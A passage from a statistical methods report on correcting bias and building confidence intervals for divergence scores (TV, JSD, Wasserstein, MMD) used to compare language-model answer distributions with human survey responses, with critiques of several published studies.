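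Finite-sample bias distorts results more as the number of options grows. Stewart simulated samples of 50 from 30 equally likely options and tested whether they matched the true distribution, using a test meant to reject a true match 5% of the time. The test takes the number of options as an input. With the plug-in JSD, it rejected 32% of true matches when given the correct number and 58% when given the number of options that appeared in the sample.

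The practical remedy is to combine rare options before computing any score, preferably using a larger survey to decide which are rare. Combining options can hide a real difference between people and the model, so the same grouping has to apply to every model in a comparison.

### The jackknife

The jackknife estimates the bias from the data, without a formula for it. The researcher computes the score $T$ from all $n$ respondents, then computes it again $n$ times, leaving out a different respondent each time. If $\bar T_{(-1)}$ is the average of these $n$ scores, the corrected score is

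$$T_{JK} = nT - (n-1)\,\bar T_{(-1)}.$$

Respondents who gave the same answer are interchangeable, so a four-option question needs only four new scores, each weighted by the number of people who chose that option.

The jackknife works when the bias is close to $c/n$ for some constant $c$. The full-sample estimate then has a bias of $c/n$, and the estimates from the smaller samples have a bias of $c/(n-1)$. Multiplying the first by $n$ and the second by $n-1$ makes both biases equal to $c$, so they cancel when subtracted. JSD has a bias of this kind, and Stewart proves that the jackknife reduces it from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. For the test sample, the jackknife gives a JSD of −0.0020, almost the same as the entropy formula gives. With 20 respondents in the running case, it overcorrects by roughly a tenth of the original bias.

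When the model's answers are also a sample, Stewart uses a two-step version. It applies the jackknife to the human answers, then applies it to the result while leaving out one model answer at a time. With $m$ model answers, this works out as

$$T_{JK} = nm\,T - m(n-1)\,\bar T_{(-h)} - n(m-1)\,\bar T_{(-a)} + (n-1)(m-1)\,\bar T_{(-h,-a)},$$

where the three averages leave out one human answer, one model answer, and one of each.

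In Stewart's simulations with 30 options and 100 respondents, the plug-in test rejected 22% of true matches and the jackknife test rejected 5%, the intended rate. But with 100 options and 50 respondents, the jackknife test rejected 90% of true matches, even when given the correct number of options. Most options then have one answer or none, so the $c/n$ approximation no longer describes the bias.

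TV is a bad candidate for the jackknife. For a perfect simulator its bias is about $b/\sqrt n$ for some constant $b$, so the cancellation is incomplete:

$$n\frac{b}{\sqrt n} - (n-1)\frac{b}{\sqrt{n-1}} = b\left(\sqrt n - \sqrt{n-1}\right) \approx \frac{b}{2\sqrt n}.$$

By this approximation, half the bias remains. An exact binomial calculation for the running case gives a stranger answer. The share of the bias that remains depends on the remainder when the sample size is divided by four:

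| Respondents | TV bias left after the jackknife |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 101 | 100% |
| 102 | 67% |
| 103 | 33% |
| 104 | 0% |

The average over a full cycle is one half, but the 0% at 100 respondents is misleading. The jackknife leaves straight lines unchanged, and each V-shaped term in TV is straight on either side of its corner, so the jackknife changes the score only when removing one respondent can move a share from one side of the V to the other. With 100 respondents, this happens only for options that exactly 25 people choose, and the jackknife lowers TV by 0.19 for each of them.

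The test sample has no count of 25, so the jackknife leaves its TV at 0.060. A sample of 25, 28, 24 and 23 does have one, and the jackknife moves its TV from the plug-in value of 0.03 to −0.16. These jumps average out to the right answer over many surveys, but they make any one score useless. With 101 respondents no sample triggers a jump, so the jackknife never changes the TV. $W_1$ has the same V shapes in its cumulative shares, so it has the same problem.

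The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so it cannot be computed for a question whose corrected divergence is negative. A researcher can instead average the corrected divergences over questions and then take the square root, though this gives more weight to large distances than averaging the distances would.

### Subtracting a simulated null

Simulation can estimate the floor for any distance. If the model's distribution is known exactly, the researcher draws $n$ answers from it, computes their distance from the same distribution, and repeats this several thousand times. The average is the score the model would get if the population matched it perfectly. Subtracting it from the test sample's scores gives about −0.009 for TV, −0.029 steps for $W_1$ and −0.0019 nats for JSD.

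Subtracting the floor needs no normal approximation, so it suits small samples and rare options. It also applies directly to the Jensen–Shannon distance. For the test sample, subtracting the floor of 0.056 from the distance of 0.043 gives −0.013.

If both sides are samples, permutation gives a similar null distribution. The researcher pools the human and model answers, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between them. Any difference between these groups is noise. The researcher repeats the split many times and subtracts the average distance from the original estimate.

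Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, used this method to test whether models can produce random draws from a stated distribution. Their benchmark has 448 tasks, such as drawing from a Poisson distribution or shuffling a short list. For each task they compared 100 model draws with 10,000 reference draws, and made 999 random splits of the pooled answers. If the splits have a mean distance of $\mu_W$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_W$, their two corrected scores are

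$$\widetilde W_1 = W_1 - \mu_W, \qquad Z = \frac{W_1-\mu_W}{\sigma_W}.$$

As a check, they scored an ordinary random number generator that samples correctly. Its average $Z$ was about −0.08, close to the expected zero, but its uncorrected JSD was 0.02. Part of that 0.02 may come from smoothing, since they computed the JSD from smoothed curves instead of counts, but it would still mislead a reader who expected a perfect sampler to score zero.

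$Z$ is useful for combining tasks with different units, but it measures evidence more than distance. If a model is clearly wrong, its $W_1$ hardly changes with more draws while $\sigma_W$ keeps shrinking, so going from 100 to 400 model draws would roughly double $Z$ with no change in the model. $\widetilde W_1$ keeps the original units and does not have this problem. The published formula for $W_1$ pairs the sorted values of two equally large samples. With samples of 100 and 10,000 values, the right calculation is instead the area between the two cumulative curves.

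A permutation null can be too large when the model is poor, because the pool mixes two different distributions. Suppose 100 people all answer yes and 100 model draws are all no. The TV is 1, and if both sides really are unanimous, it has no sampling error. But the pool is half yes and half no, so random splits of it have an average TV of about 0.056, and subtracting that gives a "corrected" TV of 0.94. This matters less in the design of Abaskohi and colleagues, where the reference draws make up 99% of the pool.

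### Subtracting the analytic floor

This correction takes the least computation when the floor comes from a formula. Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtract the analytic TV floor from each score and call the result excess error (excess distance in this report). They chose the analytic floor because it is available for every subgroup and question without further simulation.

Subtracting the floor gives the correct TV on average only for a perfect simulator. On the yes/no question with 100 respondents, the floor is 0.040. A model that is 10 points off has an average measured TV of 0.101, which is almost exactly right, but subtracting the floor reduces it to 0.061. For a model that is 5 points off, the subtraction reduces the average from 0.058 to 0.018. Once the true gap is larger than about half a standard error, or 2.5 points here, subtracting the floor leaves a larger average error than making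 no correction.

The four-option model with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 shows the same pattern. Its true TV is 0.20 and its measured TV averages 0.205. Subtraction lowers that average to 0.136, which changes the bias from 0.005 to −0.064. Subtracting a simulated null works no better here, because it also removes the noise that a perfect model would face.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge the problem and describe their excess errors as understated. That is a reasonable defence when the conclusion is that models do badly, because the true errors are even larger. It is weaker for comparisons between groups of different sizes. For example, a model that is off by 20 points on an evenly split yes/no question has an average excess distance of 0.115 in a group of 20 and 0.187 in a group of 1,000, so it seems to do much better on the small group.

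Overcorrection may explain a small oddity in their results. They asked whether models do worse on rare combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, whose raw error of 0.277 consists of 0.099 of expected noise and 0.178 of excess. After subtracting the expected noise, they found a weak tendency toward larger errors for typical profiles (a rank correlation of 0.13). Overcorrection would produce this tendency because rare profiles have smaller samples, so it lowers their scores most. In groups of at least 100 people, where they used no correction, the correlation was only 0.04 and not statistically significant. Both results are consistent with their main conclusion that rare profiles are not especially hard to simulate.

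### Measures with an exact correction

The trouble with TV comes from the absolute value. Squaring the differences instead gives a distance whose bias does not depend on the model at all:

$$D^2(p,q) = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2.$$

For each option, the sample share $\hat p_i$ equals $p_i$ plus an error with mean zero and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p_i-q_i)^2\right] = (p_i-q_i)^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n},$$

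because the cross term averages to zero. The second term is the bias. It contains the unknown $p_i$, but $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ averages $p_i(1-p_i)(n-1)/n$, so dividing it by $n-1$ gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. The corrected distance is

$$\widehat{D^2} = \sum_i(\hat p_i-q_i)^2 - \frac{1-\sum_i \hat p_i^2}{n-1}.$$

In a simple random sample, this estimate is right on average for every model and every sample size of two or more. If the model's shares come from $m$ draws, their estimated variance, $(1-\sum_i\hat q_i^2)/(m-1)$, is also subtracted.

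For the test sample, the squared differences add up to 0.0038, and subtracting the correction of 0.0075 gives −0.0037. For the model with shares from 0.40 to 0.10, the true squared distance is 0.050. Over many surveys, the plug-in estimate averages 0.0575 and the corrected estimate averages 0.050.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used this distance to compare real subgroups with the whole population because subgroups defined by more traits are smaller, so leftover noise would make them look more distinctive. Their correction divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which leaves $1/n$ of the bias. With 20 people and four equally popular options, the remaining bias is 0.0019. They report average distances of 0.0082 for subgroups defined by one trait and 0.0204 for those defined by three. Even if every three-trait subgroup had only 20 people, removing the remaining bias would reduce the growth from 2.5-fold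 to about 2.3-fold, so the average distance would still increase with more traits.

An exact correction removes the bias but not the noise. In the running example, a single corrected distance has a standard deviation of 0.006. With 20 respondents, the standard deviation is 0.03, more than half of the 0.050 for the poor model above. The estimate becomes useful when the researcher averages it over many questions. Squared units are also harder to explain than TV, and large gaps dominate the average.

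The same correction works on an ordered scale, with cumulative shares in place of shares:

$$\widehat{C^2} = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}(\hat P_j-Q_j)^2 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\hat P_j(1-\hat P_j).$$

Like $W_1$, $\widehat{C^2}$ takes account of the order of the options. Twice its value is an unbiased estimate of the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between a human answer and a model answer, minus the average distance between two human answers, minus the average distance between two model answers. For the test sample, $\widehat{C^2}$ is 0.0026 − 0.0063, which is also −0.0037.

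Thinking in pairs of answers extends the method to free text. Let $k(x,y)$ be a similarity score between two answers, called a kernel, that equals 1 for identical answers and falls towards 0 as their embeddings move apart. For $n$ human answers $x_i$ and $m$ model answers $y_j$, the unbiased form of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}^2} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

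The condition $i\neq j$ removes the bias by excluding self-pairs. An answer is always perfectly similar to itself, so including these pairs would make each sample look more homogeneous than its population and inflate the estimated distance between the two samples. If $k$ is 1 when two answers are the same option and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to $\widehat{D^2}$ with both sides sampled.

For embeddings, the kernel score has a large advantage over $W_1$. Self-pairs add a bias of at most $1/n+1/m$ whatever the embedding dimension $d$, and leaving them out removes that bias exactly, whereas the $W_1$ floor may shrink only as $n^{-1/d}$. But which differences count depends on the kernel. Nearly all answers look equally unlike each other if it falls off very quickly, and they all look alike if it falls off very slowly. The researcher should fix the kernel before seeing any model's score and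 use the same one throughout.

### Many options and few answers

None of the above corrections to JSD or TV is reliable when most options have no answers. The problem is most severe for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is related to JSD. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so its plug-in estimate can be infinite when one sample contains an option that the other lacks.

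A common fix is to add a small pseudocount, such as half an answer, to every option. This pulls the human shares towards an even split and therefore favours models that spread their answers too widely, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the models they tested did. The effect is tiny with 100 respondents and four options, but the pseudocounts can outweigh the data when there are more options than respondents.

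*Bayesian estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for categorical systems* (Camaglia, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) presents a more careful Bayesian method. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a set of assumptions about which distributions are plausible, and updates it with the data. The usual prior for shares is the Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how even the shares tend to be. When there are many options, fixing this parameter makes nearly all plausible distributions equally spread out, which largely determines the estimated divergence before any data are seen. The new method instead averages over many values of the parameter for each of the two distributions, weighted so that small and large divergences are about equally likely under the prior.

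For given parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, human counts $n_i$ and model counts $m_i$, the expected divergence is

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i+\alpha}{n+K\alpha}\Big[\psi(m+K\beta)-\psi(m_i+\beta)-\psi(n+K\alpha+1)+\psi(n_i+\alpha+1)\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. The final estimate averages this over the parameters, giving more weight to the values that fit the counts well.

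In tests with 400, 8,000 and 160,000 options, the method in most cases needed fewer answers to come within 5% of the true divergence than several pseudocounts and an earlier bias-corrected estimator. The first of these tests used distributions drawn from Dirichlet priors, which favours the method, but the method also did well with many options on sequences that did not fit the prior.

We can infer little from these tests about ordinary survey questions. In the running example, a single prior with $\alpha=1$ makes the estimate worse. The plug-in KL divergence between the test sample and the perfect simulator's exact probabilities is 0.008 nats, while the formula above gives 0.021. The formula averages the divergence over all the distributions that are plausible given the sample, and nearly all of them differ from the model. The full mixture would give more weight to even distributions here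 and should do better, but it still cannot return zero or a negative value, so a perfect simulator's average score over many questions would remain positive.

Polynomial approximation replaces the V-shaped function $|p_i-q_i|$ in TV with a polynomial close to it. The absolute difference has no unbiased estimate, but a polynomial of degree at most $n$ does, because a sample of $n$ people gives unbiased estimates of the powers of $p_i$ up to the $n$-th. For example, the proportion of pairs of different respondents who both chose option $i$ is an unbiased estimate of $p_i^2$.

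The simplest useful polynomial has degree two. If the true difference $x$ lies between $-c$ and $c$, then

$$|x| \approx \frac{x^2}{c}+\frac{c}{8},$$

with an error of at most $c/8$. Take $c=0.087$ in the running case, which is two standard errors of a share. The estimated TV is then $\widehat{D^2}/2c + c/4$, and its bias is at most 0.022 if every true difference is within the limit, compared with a floor of 0.069. The test sample's TV falls from 0.060 to 0.000. Differences clearly outside the limit need the plug-in estimate, which has little bias there anyway.

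Polynomials of higher degree follow the V more closely, but they also amplify sampling noise, so the best degree grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. In theory, when there are very many options, a good estimator of this type does about as well with $n$ answers as the plug-in estimate does with $n\ln n$. This could help with word frequencies, but the added complexity is hard to justify for a question with four or five options.

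### Negative estimates

Unbiased estimates of a distance must sometimes be negative, even though the distance itself never is. If the true distance is zero, the estimates average zero, so some must be negative unless all are exactly zero. In the running case, about 61% of corrected JSDs for a perfect simulator are negative, because many small negative values balance a few large positive ones from unlucky samples.

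Replacing negative values with zero brings back part of the bias. In the first section's example of two respondents on an evenly split question, a perfect simulator scores a TV of 0 or 0.5 with equal chance. Subtracting the floor of 0.25 gives −0.25 or 0.25, which average to the correct value of zero. If the researcher changes −0.25 to 0, the average becomes 0.125, which is half the original bias.

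For JSD with 100 respondents, setting negative estimates to zero restores about 31% of the original bias, or 0.0012 nats. This is less than half the standard deviation of a single estimate, but about 12 standard errors when averaging over 1,000 independent questions. The restored bias is larger for smaller samples, so it also distorts comparisons between large and small groups.

Researchers should keep negative corrected scores until they have finished averaging. If the final average is negative, they should report it as it is, with its uncertainty. A negative average means that the data show no distance between the model and the population, but it does not make the model better than one with a corrected score of zero. Ranking single questions by their negative scores would only rank noise.

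### Corrected scores or raw scores beside a floor

Instead of correcting the plug-in score, researchers can publish it next to its sampling floor, for example "TV 0.060, floor 0.069". Readers can then see that a perfect model could easily have got this score. This approach requires no assumption about how far off the model is, and other researchers can apply their own correction later.

For TV and $W_1$, this is usually the better choice, because subtracting the floor overcorrects for all but the best models. Subtraction also cannot change the ranking of models whose exact probabilities are scored against the same respondents if the floor comes from the human data, because every score then drops by the same amount.

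Reporting a raw score beside its floor works less well when the result is an average over groups of different sizes, because a reader cannot tell how much of a difference between averages is noise. Dividing by the floor does not solve this. In the study by Rennard and Xypolopoulos, GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 0.212 for one-trait groups to 0.269 for three-trait groups, but fell from 2.7 to 1.8 times the measured noise level because the three-trait groups were smaller and noisier. The squared distance is better for this comparison because it can be corrected exactly, although its units are less familiar. The researcher can still report the raw TV for interpretation.

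| Case | Suitable correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| JSD, a few options that all have several answers | Jackknife or the entropy formula | Correcting only one of the two entropies |
| JSD, some options with few or no answers | Combine rare options first, then use the jackknife | Hiding a real difference within a combined option |
| TV or $W_1$, one sample size | None: report the raw score beside its floor | Readers subtract the floor themselves |
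| TV or $W_1$, model close to perfect | Subtract a simulated or analytic floor | Understates the error if the model is worse than assumed |
| Human and model answers both sampled, any distance | Subtract the mean of a permutation null | Null too large when a poor model makes up much of the pool |
| Groups of different sizes | Unbiased squared distance, using cumulative shares for ordered answers | Noisy for single questions, and large gaps dominate |
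| Free-text answers as embeddings | Unbiased MMD or energy distance | The result depends on the kernel or distance chosen |
| Hundreds of options or more, few answers each | Dirichlet mixture for KL, polynomial approximation for TV | Little evidence from survey data |

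## Confidence intervals for a divergence score

A corrected score can still be far from the true distance, because it comes from one survey and another survey could give a different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the researcher repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true distance. Researchers usually compute the interval with the bootstrap, but this method fails for the models closest to the human distribution.

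### The percentile bootstrap

The researcher draws 100 respondents at random from the 100 in the test sample (29, 22, 27 and 22 answers), putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. This resample might contain 33, 19, 26 and 22 answers, which gives a perfect simulator a TV of 0.09. The researcher repeats the draw at least 1,000 times, sorts the scores, and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the percentile interval. *New confidence interval methods for Shannon index* (2022) defines it the same way for entropy.

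For the test sample, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.16 for TV and from 0.0004 to 0.017 nats for JSD. Both intervals exclude the true distance, which is zero.

### A second dose of noise

The bootstrap assumes that resamples differ from the sample in the same way that the sample differs from the population. This roughly holds for the shares, but not for their distance to the model, because each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the sample, and the distance includes both.

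Resampling adds about as much sampling error as the original sample already had, so the variance of each share's error doubles. TV scales with the standard deviation of the errors, so a perfect simulator's average TV rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$, from 0.069 in the samples to 0.098 in the resamples. JSD scales with the variance, so its average doubles, from 0.0038 to 0.0075 nats. The test sample happens to be slightly closer to the human distribution than the average sample, so its resamples have a lower mean TV of 0.086 and a lower mean JSD of 0.0057 nats.

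The interval can start at zero only if at least 2.5% of the resamples match the model exactly. In the running case, at most about one resample in a thousand contains exactly 25 of each answer, so the percentile interval essentially never includes zero. The problem can be harder to notice with yes/no questions. If the population splits evenly and 100 people answer, the interval includes zero in 87% of surveys because enough resamples split 50–50. With 101 people, no resample can split evenly, so the interval never includes zero.

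A larger survey does not fix this, so statisticians call such a bootstrap inconsistent. With 10,000 respondents, a perfect simulator's score averages 0.0069 in the samples and 0.0098 in the resamples, the same ratio as before.

*New confidence interval methods for Shannon index* recommends Bayesian credible intervals when the bootstrap scores are skewed. These would not help much here, because with a flat prior, the populations drawn from the posterior vary around the sample roughly as the bootstrap resamples do. Their divergences from the model therefore also include extra noise on top of the sample's own sampling error.

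### Where the theory breaks down

The bootstrap works for a score that responds to small changes in the shares roughly as a straight line would. TV does not always do so. If the human shares change by small amounts $h_i$, the change in TV is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{p_i\neq q_i}\operatorname{sign}(p_i-q_i)\,h_i+\sum_{p_i=q_i}|h_i|\Big].$$

The first sum is linear in $h$. The second sum covers the options where the human and model shares are equal. The score has a corner at those points, so it has no ordinary derivative there. The same is true of $W_1$ wherever the human and model cumulative shares are equal.

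The population may lie exactly at a corner, but the sample almost always lies slightly to one side, so the resamples are centered on the wrong part of the curve. Dümbgen identified this failure in 1993, and Fang and Santos developed the general theory in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014). Sommerfeld and Munk applied both results in *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) and concluded that the ordinary bootstrap fails for the Wasserstein distance.

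JSD curves smoothly to its minimum at zero distance, so its linear term vanishes there and only the curvature remains. *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy* (2019) proves that the standard bootstrap fails here too, as long as the curvature is not zero.

Both problems disappear when the model is clearly wrong. For the model with shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the average resampled $W_1$ is almost exactly the sample's $W_1$, so the percentile interval is reasonable.

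### Repairing the bootstrap

The basic interval reflects the percentile interval around the observed score $T$, so if the percentile interval runs from $L$ to $U$, the basic interval runs from $2T-U$ to $2T-L$. It is reflected because if the resamples score too high, the original sample probably did too. For the test sample, the basic interval is −0.04 to 0.09 for TV and −0.013 to 0.0034 for JSD, and both intervals contain zero.

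It is not a general solution, though. We can calculate how often each interval contains the true TV on a yes/no question with an evenly split population and 100 respondents:

| True gap between model and population | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 96% | 94% |

The basic interval does worst when the true gap between the model and the population is about one standard error. Suppose the true gap is 0.05 but the sample lands within 0.02 of the model. The resampled scores cannot fall below zero, so $L$ is zero and the interval ends at 0.04 or lower, which misses the true gap. This happens in 24% of surveys.

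A researcher can also use the bootstrap to estimate the bias, as the resamples' mean score minus $T$, and subtract that estimate from $T$. For a perfect simulator, this removes the JSD bias to first order, since the estimate is 0.0075 − 0.0038 = 0.0037 nats, about the whole floor. For TV the estimate is 0.098 − 0.069 = 0.029, which leaves a bias of 0.040. The test sample's corrected scores are −0.0019 nats for JSD and 0.034 for TV. An interval needs twice this shift, because its ends include noise from both the original sample and the resampling.

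*Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention* (2025), a study of library loans, used 500 resamples to estimate the JSD between groups of borrowers and the uncertainty of that estimate. It limited each group's list to the 10,000 most popular books because the method works best when loans outnumber titles. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) warns that the estimated bias is itself noisy, and that the bootstrap is particularly unsuitable when every answer in a sample is the same. If 20 respondents all choose one option, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. But even if 14% of the population would choose something else, a sample of 20 would still be unanimous about 5% of the time.

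Dümbgen's own remedy was to draw resamples of $m$ people, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The resampling noise is then much larger than the noise already in the sample, so the sample's position beside the corner matters less. The researcher multiplies the differences $T^*-T$ by $\sqrt{m/n}$ to return them to the scale of the full survey. For a perfect simulator, the fraction of the TV bias that this leaves uncorrected is

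$$1+\sqrt{m/n}-\sqrt{1+m/n}.$$

With 100 respondents, ordinary resamples leave a bias of about 0.040. Drawing only 20 respondents with replacement lowers the bias to about 0.024, and drawing 10 lowers it to about 0.018. Subsampling, which draws the smaller group without replacement, leaves a bias of about 0.031 with 20 respondents.

The theory requires $m$ to grow while $m/n$ shrinks to zero, which does not determine what $m$ should be for 100 respondents. *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (2026) calls this rule sufficient rather than optimal, because a very small $m$ approximates the large-sample distribution badly. In the simulations of *Estimation and inference for the Wasserstein distance between mixing measures* (2022), the method seemed to do worse than the alternatives. For JSD, the researcher also does not know which scaling factor to use,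 because the right one is $m/n$ if the true JSD is zero and $\sqrt{m/n}$ otherwise.

Fang and Santos proposed putting the resampling errors directly into the derivative. When the distance is zero, this means measuring each resample's TV from the original sample instead of from the model. These distances contain noise from only one round of sampling and average 0.069, as they should. When the distance is not zero, the researcher must first decide which human and model shares to treat as equal. For JSD, *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy* credits Babu with a similar correction in 1984, which subtracts the linear part of each resampled change and keeps the curvature.

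If the model's answers are also a sample, both resamples can be drawn from the combined human and model answers. *Limit distribution theory for smooth p-Wasserstein distances* (2022) proves that, for a smoothed Wasserstein distance, this gives the right distribution when the two populations are equal. Like the permutation null in the previous section, this distribution describes how a perfect model would score, so it can be used to test equality but not to construct a confidence interval for a model that differs from the human population.

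### The large-sample distribution of JSD

For JSD, we can do without resampling. Stewart shows that the estimate is approximately normal when the two distributions differ. To find its standard error with exact model probabilities, give each respondent who chose option $i$ the value

$$g_i=\tfrac12\ln\frac{2\hat p_i}{\hat p_i+q_i}.$$

The standard error is the standard deviation of these values across respondents, divided by $\sqrt n$. For the model with shares from 0.40 to 0.10, the standard error with 100 respondents is about 0.012, compared with a true JSD of 0.028.

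If the distributions are equal, every $g_i$ is zero in the population, so the normal approximation does not apply, and $8n$ times the plug-in JSD has a chi-squared limit. If the model's shares come from $m$ draws, the multiplier is $8/(1/n+1/m)$ instead of $8n$.

For fairly good models, the standard error of the estimated JSD is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}/2n}$, where $n$ is the number of respondents. The true JSD is therefore more than two standard errors from zero only when it exceeds about $2/n$, or 0.02 nats with 100 respondents. Below that threshold, a symmetric normal interval may be unreliable.

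Stewart's interval is the jackknifed JSD plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. By the chi-squared approximation, its coverage near zero is better than one might expect. It contains the true value in about 93% of surveys for a perfect simulator in the running case, and in about 90% when the true JSD is 0.005. But nearly all its misses for a perfect simulator come from samples that match the model unusually well, where the whole interval lies below zero and a reader could easily mistake it for a computing error.

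Inverting a test keeps negative values out of the confidence interval. The interval contains every possible true distance for which a score as extreme as the observed one would not be unusual. When the true JSD is near zero, $8n$ times the plug-in JSD follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squares of independent, unit-variance normal variables whose means need not be zero. Its noncentrality, the sum of the squared means, is $8n$ times the true JSD.

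The test sample's JSD of 0.0019 gives a value of 1.52. A perfect simulator scores at least that high in 68% of surveys, so the interval includes zero. If the true JSD were 0.0085, a score this low would occur in only 2.5% of surveys, so 0.0085 is the interval's upper limit.

For TV, different populations at the same distance can produce different amounts of noise. A safe method is to collect every population that a chi-squared test would not reject given the sample, and report the smallest and largest TV between the model and these populations. The resulting interval is usually wider than necessary. These are the 95% intervals for the test sample, whose true distance is zero:

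| Method | TV | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.0004 to 0.0167 |
| Basic bootstrap | −0.04 to 0.09 | −0.0129 to 0.0034 |
| Jackknife and normal standard error | unsuitable | −0.0080 to 0.0040 |
| Inverted test | 0 to 0.19 | 0 to 0.0085 |

The inverted test is the best choice for a single question when the model might be close to the population. If the model is clearly far from it, the percentile interval is simpler and does little harm.

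### What to resample

A confidence interval accounts only for what the researcher allows to vary, so the same data can give several quite different intervals, each supporting a different claim.

| Unit resampled | Claim the interval can support |
|---|---|
| Respondents | The distance between these model outputs and the human population, on these questions |
| Model draws | The distance between the model's underlying distribution and these respondents, on these questions |
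| Respondents and model draws | The distance between model and population, on these questions |
| Questions | The average score on similar questions |
| Clusters, such as survey waves | The average score in similar waves |

If the same people answered several questions, the researcher should resample whole respondents with all their answers. Resampling each question separately would ignore that an unusual sample of respondents affects all the scores.

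Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, resampled only the human answers. They compared three models with 63 demographic groups from the World Values Survey on the importance of God in people's lives, rated from 1 to 10. The groups had as few as 10 respondents. For each group, they drew 1,000 resamples and recomputed normalized $W_1$ against a fixed set of 100 model answers. The intervals were about 0.30 wide in the smallest groups and less than 0.05 wide in groups of more than 300.

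They treated the model's answers as fixed, so their intervals describe those 100 answers and not the model's underlying distribution. This may matter little for Bielik-11B, which gave the answer 5 in 90% of its draws for one group of American men. It would matter more for a model whose answers varied as much as Americans' answers do (a standard deviation of 3.4 points). If such a model were clearly biased in one direction, its 100 draws would contribute a standard error of 0.038, about twice the contribution of 350 American respondents.

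Czolgowski and Iyasele then sensibly chose the worst groups for each model by the lower end of the interval instead of the score, since a high score in a tiny group could be noise. The extra noise from resampling should also have little effect on this ranking, because the groups of interest are those far from the model. That noise would be a serious problem if they had used the same lower ends to show that a model was imperfect. In a group of 15 with answers spread evenly over the ten points, a perfect simulator's score would average 0.087 in the samples and about 0.12 in the resamples.

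In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models with Korean shoppers who answered questions about buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. To get intervals for their average JSD and Wasserstein scores, they resampled the 12 promotions 10,000 times. The intervals show how much the average depends on the choice of promotions, but not how much it depends on the choice of shoppers. The respondents saw all 12 promotions, so an unrepresentative group could shift every score in the same direction without making the scores differ more from each other.

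With only 12 conditions to resample, a percentile interval for their average is also typically about 15% narrower than the standard $t$ interval. The conditions are combinations of four promotion types and three brands, not a random selection from all promotions, so it is hard to say which wider set of promotions the interval describes.

In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) resampled both the human and the model answers. They tested whether rewording prompts made three models less likely to give socially approved answers, using 5,441 respondents from the American National Election Studies and an equal number of simulated respondents. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew one human resample and compared it with a new resample of the model's answers under each prompt. Because all prompts share the same human resample, its noise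 largely cancels when they subtract one prompt's JSD from another's.

The bootstrap's failure near zero doesn't matter with samples this large, because the models' average JSDs ranged from 0.090 to 0.180, far above the floor of about 0.0001 (in base 2) for a three-option question.

Chapala and colleagues also computed intervals across questions, and most of them included zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, neutral third-person wording reduced the average JSD by 0.026, but the interval ran from a reduction of 0.058 to an increase of 0.005. They therefore did not claim that the improvement would carry over to other questions. More respondents would hardly have narrowed the interval, because the effect varied a lot between the nine questions averaged.

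A confidence interval should account for clustering when questions share a source of error. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 20 from each of five survey waves, and scores in the same wave have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times what it would be for independent questions, so the interval should be 1.7 times as wide. Resampling whole waves accounts for this correlation in principle, but five waves are too few for the method to work reliably.

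### Averaging over many questions

Resampling questions keeps each question's original score, so it adds no more respondent noise but leaves the bias in each score. If different people answered each question, the spread of the scores already includes the respondent noise, so there is no need to resample respondents as well.

In the running case, a perfect simulator's TV has a mean of 0.069 and a standard deviation of 0.030. Suppose a benchmark averages many such questions, each with 100 fresh respondents:

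| Questions | Typical 95% interval for average TV |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 to 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.063 to 0.075 |
| 500 | 0.066 to 0.072 |

The true distance is zero in every row. With 500 questions, the average is about 50 standard errors from zero, so a researcher who relied on this interval would be almost certain that a perfect model was flawed. The interval does correctly describe the average plug-in score on questions of this kind with 100 respondents each.

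Resampling respondents within each question would be worse still, because the percentile interval for 500 questions would run from roughly 0.095 to 0.101 and exclude the observed average of 0.069.

The solution is to correct each question's score before averaging, then resample the corrected scores. With the jackknifed JSD, a perfect simulator's average over 500 questions would be close to zero, with an interval of about ±0.0003 nats. The unbiased squared distance works the same way, again provided the researcher keeps the negative scores.

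### Two models scored on the same respondents

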